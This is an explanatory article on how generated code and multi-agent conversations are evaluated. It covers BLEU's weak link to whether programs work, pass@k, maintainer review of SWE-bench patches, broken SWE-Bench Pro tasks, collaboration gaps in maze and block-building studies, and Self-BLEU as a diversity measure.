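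Chen and colleagues ran the tests on Codex's solutions and calculated each one's BLEU score against the reference. For four randomly chosen problems, they plotted the scores of the working solutions beside those of the failing ones. The two curves overlapped heavily, so BLEU could not reliably tell working solutions from failing ones, and failing solutions often scored higher. They add that a solution that fails a test must behave differently from the reference on at least one input, so the high-scoring failures can't be correct programs that the tests wrongly rejected. They concluded that raising a model's BLEU score may not make its programs work more often.

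Even if the curves overlap, BLEU may still be weakly related to whether a program works. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2023) measured this relationship in *CodeBERTScore*, using HumanEval problems in four programming languages. The rank correlation between BLEU and whether a program worked was 0.36 for Java, 0.35 for Python, 0.34 for JavaScript and 0.30 for C++. BLEU is therefore better than guessing, but not good enough to pick out the working programs.

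Adapting overlap metrics to code has helped only a little. CodeBLEU, which also compares the two programs' structure and data flow, did worse than BLEU in all four languages. CrystalBLEU, which ignores the 500 most common n-grams so that stock phrases don't raise the score, also did worse than BLEU in all four. Zhou and colleagues' own metric, a version of BERTScore for code, reached between 0.37 and 0.42, although METEOR did slightly better in Java and JavaScript.

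Their paper also has a longer example, in which the reference is a Java method that finds the position of an item in a list. BLEU gives a higher score to a version that only reports whether the item is in the list than to one that finds the position with a different kind of loop.

### Running the tests

Chen and colleagues argued that a program should count as correct if it passes its tests, since that is how programmers judge code themselves. Researchers who translated programs between programming languages had already begun to use tests this way. Tests accept any program that behaves like the reference, but they take more work than BLEU because someone has to write them. Running unknown code is also risky, so Chen and colleagues built an isolated environment for it.

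They reported results as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes. They generated n attempts per problem, counted the number c that passed, and calculated

pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)]

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the share of choices that contain no passing attempt. If 2 of 5 attempts pass, 3 of the 10 ways to choose two attempts contain only failures, so pass@2 is 0.7. Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts per problem.

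Codex solved 28.8% of the problems in one attempt and 70.2% in 100 attempts. Reaching the second figure requires someone to run the tests and pick out an attempt that passes, which a person who has just asked for a new function usually can't do. Chen and colleagues also compared three ways of choosing an attempt from a version of Codex with further training. A random attempt worked 37.7% of the time, the one out of 100 to which the model gave the highest average probability worked 44.5% of the time, and one out of 100 chosen with the tests worked 77.5% of the time.

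### Where tests fall short

A test checks only the inputs its writer thought of. The wrong program in the table above, with `<` in place of `>`, passes a test in which both numbers are 3. A faulty program can therefore pass a small set of tests, and programs can also have faults that no ordinary test checks for.

Later benchmarks use tasks from real software projects. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems that people reported in open-source projects, and a model has to change the project's code so that hidden tests pass. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review models' changes as if deciding whether to accept them. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025,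 as well as 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted, without being told which were which.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so a rejection doesn't always mean that a change is bad. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have turned down about half of the models' changes that had passed the tests. On average, the models' success rate was 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests. Some rejected changes were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other parts of the code or didn't solve the problem.

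METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. The models had one attempt each, while human contributors usually revise their work after comments, and newer models might do better. The tests rarely made the opposite error of rejecting a valid solution. Maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 problems and found this error in only one.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the tasks or their solutions in training. The paper recommends a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

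In July 2026 the company withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review in which five software engineers examined each task found 249. If 30% is right, only 70% of the tasks are sound, so at least about ten points of the 80.3% pass rate must come from broken tasks.

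Some of these tasks had tests that checked too little and accepted incomplete work. Others had descriptions that left out requirements or misled models. Some tests were also too strict and rejected working programs that differed from the original solution in details the task never mentioned. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* (2026), reports that some tests require exactly the same class names as the original code. Like an overlap metric, such a test marks down a correct solution for its wording.

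### Grading a pair by what it achieves

Builders can be graded in the same way as programmers. In *MLLMs Construction Company*, Sarzotti, Duca and colleagues (2025) had two copies of a Mistral model build structures out of coloured blocks. One copy knew the target structure and gave instructions, and the other placed the blocks. The researchers measured how much the finished structure overlapped with the target, trying all 24 rotations so that a correct structure lying on its side still counted. They rejected BLEU and ROUGE because of their known shortcomings. Another language model rated from 1 to 5 how much each conversation resembled those of people doing the same task.

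The pairs did best when the instructor received the target as a list of coordinates, with an average overlap of 0.22, compared with 0.15 when it received pictures. However, the average rating was lower for coordinates (2.55) than for pictures (2.80). With 20 structures in each condition, that gap is five rating points in total, so it may be due to chance. Success was rare in every condition, and the only structure the pairs built perfectly was an L-shape of three blocks.

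Davidson and colleagues did not score the style of the conversation. In their study, first published in November 2025 and revised for a conference in 2026, 32 models worked through mazes with copies of themselves, with each agent holding half of the map. The agents had to agree on every move and could make only one move at a time. They could talk however they liked for up to 50 turns, but had to use a set phrase to end the conversation.

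The score is

weighted outcome = (a − b) ÷ a

where a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and b is the distance that remains from the last valid position. If the shortest route has 8 steps and the pair stops 2 steps short, the score is 0.75. A pair that ends further from the goal than it started gets a negative score.

To separate the difficulty of talking from the difficulty of the maze, Davidson and colleagues also tested each model alone, once with the full map and once with both half-maps. About half of the models solved nearly every maze with the full map, and about a third scored significantly lower when they had to combine two half-maps. Almost every model did reliably worse with a partner than alone with both half-maps, although the pair had the same information. The researchers call this the collaboration gap. Small models trained to imitate larger ones seemed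 to lose the most.

When two different models worked together, their score depended on which one started the conversation. Two copies of OpenAI's o3 scored 0.88 on average, and two copies of the smaller GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.39. A mixed pair scored 0.77 when o3 started and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did.

The scores alone can't explain that difference, because the models and the kind of maze were the same, so the researchers went back to the conversations. When GPT-4.1-mini opened by suggesting a move to the right, o3 copied its style and proposed another single move, but o3 began its own conversations by writing out its whole map. Davidson and colleagues then had a large sample of conversations labelled for signs of shared understanding, such as whether the agents had agreed on where the start and the goal were. Pairs with more of these signs scored higher, even after the researchers controlled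 for model family and route length.

Stronger models scored higher than weaker ones, but they also disagreed with their partners more often, particularly about strategy and notation. In one exchange, Grok-3-mini challenged a partner that had misread its own map, and the partner corrected itself. A measure that rewarded agreement would have given that conversation a lower score, and it would also have favoured the echoing pairs in the Gothenburg study.

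The researchers got better evidence of cause from an experiment in which o3 wrote the opening message and a copy of the weaker model replaced it for the rest of the conversation. That one message raised the weak pair's score substantially. o3 had only half of the map, so it couldn't have given away the route, but it contributed a clear notation. When the researchers brought o3 in later instead, it helped less the longer the two weak models had been talking.

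Grading by outcome still requires interpreting text, because the researchers had to use a model, GPT-4.1, to extract the agreed moves from each conversation. Two other models gave similar results, but the researchers found at least one case where a pair used notation that their conversion had not anticipated. Cohere's Command A sometimes misjudged the task as complete and used the closing phrase too early, so its low scores partly reflect trouble with the rules of the exercise.

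### Measuring repetition on purpose

BLEU is still useful for checking whether texts repeat each other, as in NavComposer's test for repetitive walking directions. Researchers call the score Self-BLEU when they use it to compare a system's outputs with one another.

In *Single-Agent Generation Surpasses Multi-Agent Systems in Semantic Diversity*, Cui, Peng and colleagues (2026) used Self-BLEU as a secondary measure of how varied agents' ideas are. They gave models 300 open-ended questions, such as what would happen if people could read minds, and a list of 2 to 16 perspectives to answer from. In one setting, a single model wrote all the answers in one go. In another, a separate agent answered from each perspective, and the agents could read each other's answers only in later rounds.

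Cui and colleagues' main measure was the Vendi score, which uses numerical representations of meaning. It is 1 if all the answers mean the same thing and rises to the number of answers if they have nothing in common. They preferred it because shared words are a poor guide to shared ideas. For example, "use a brick as a doorstop" and "use a brick as a paperweight" are different ideas, but their BLEU score against each other is 0.76. "Prop the door open with a brick" repeats the first idea but scores 0 against it.

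In the experiment, the single model gave the most varied answers on the Vendi score, and Self-BLEU showed a similar trend. The separate agents' answers varied least, probably because agents that can't see each other's answers often come up with the same one.
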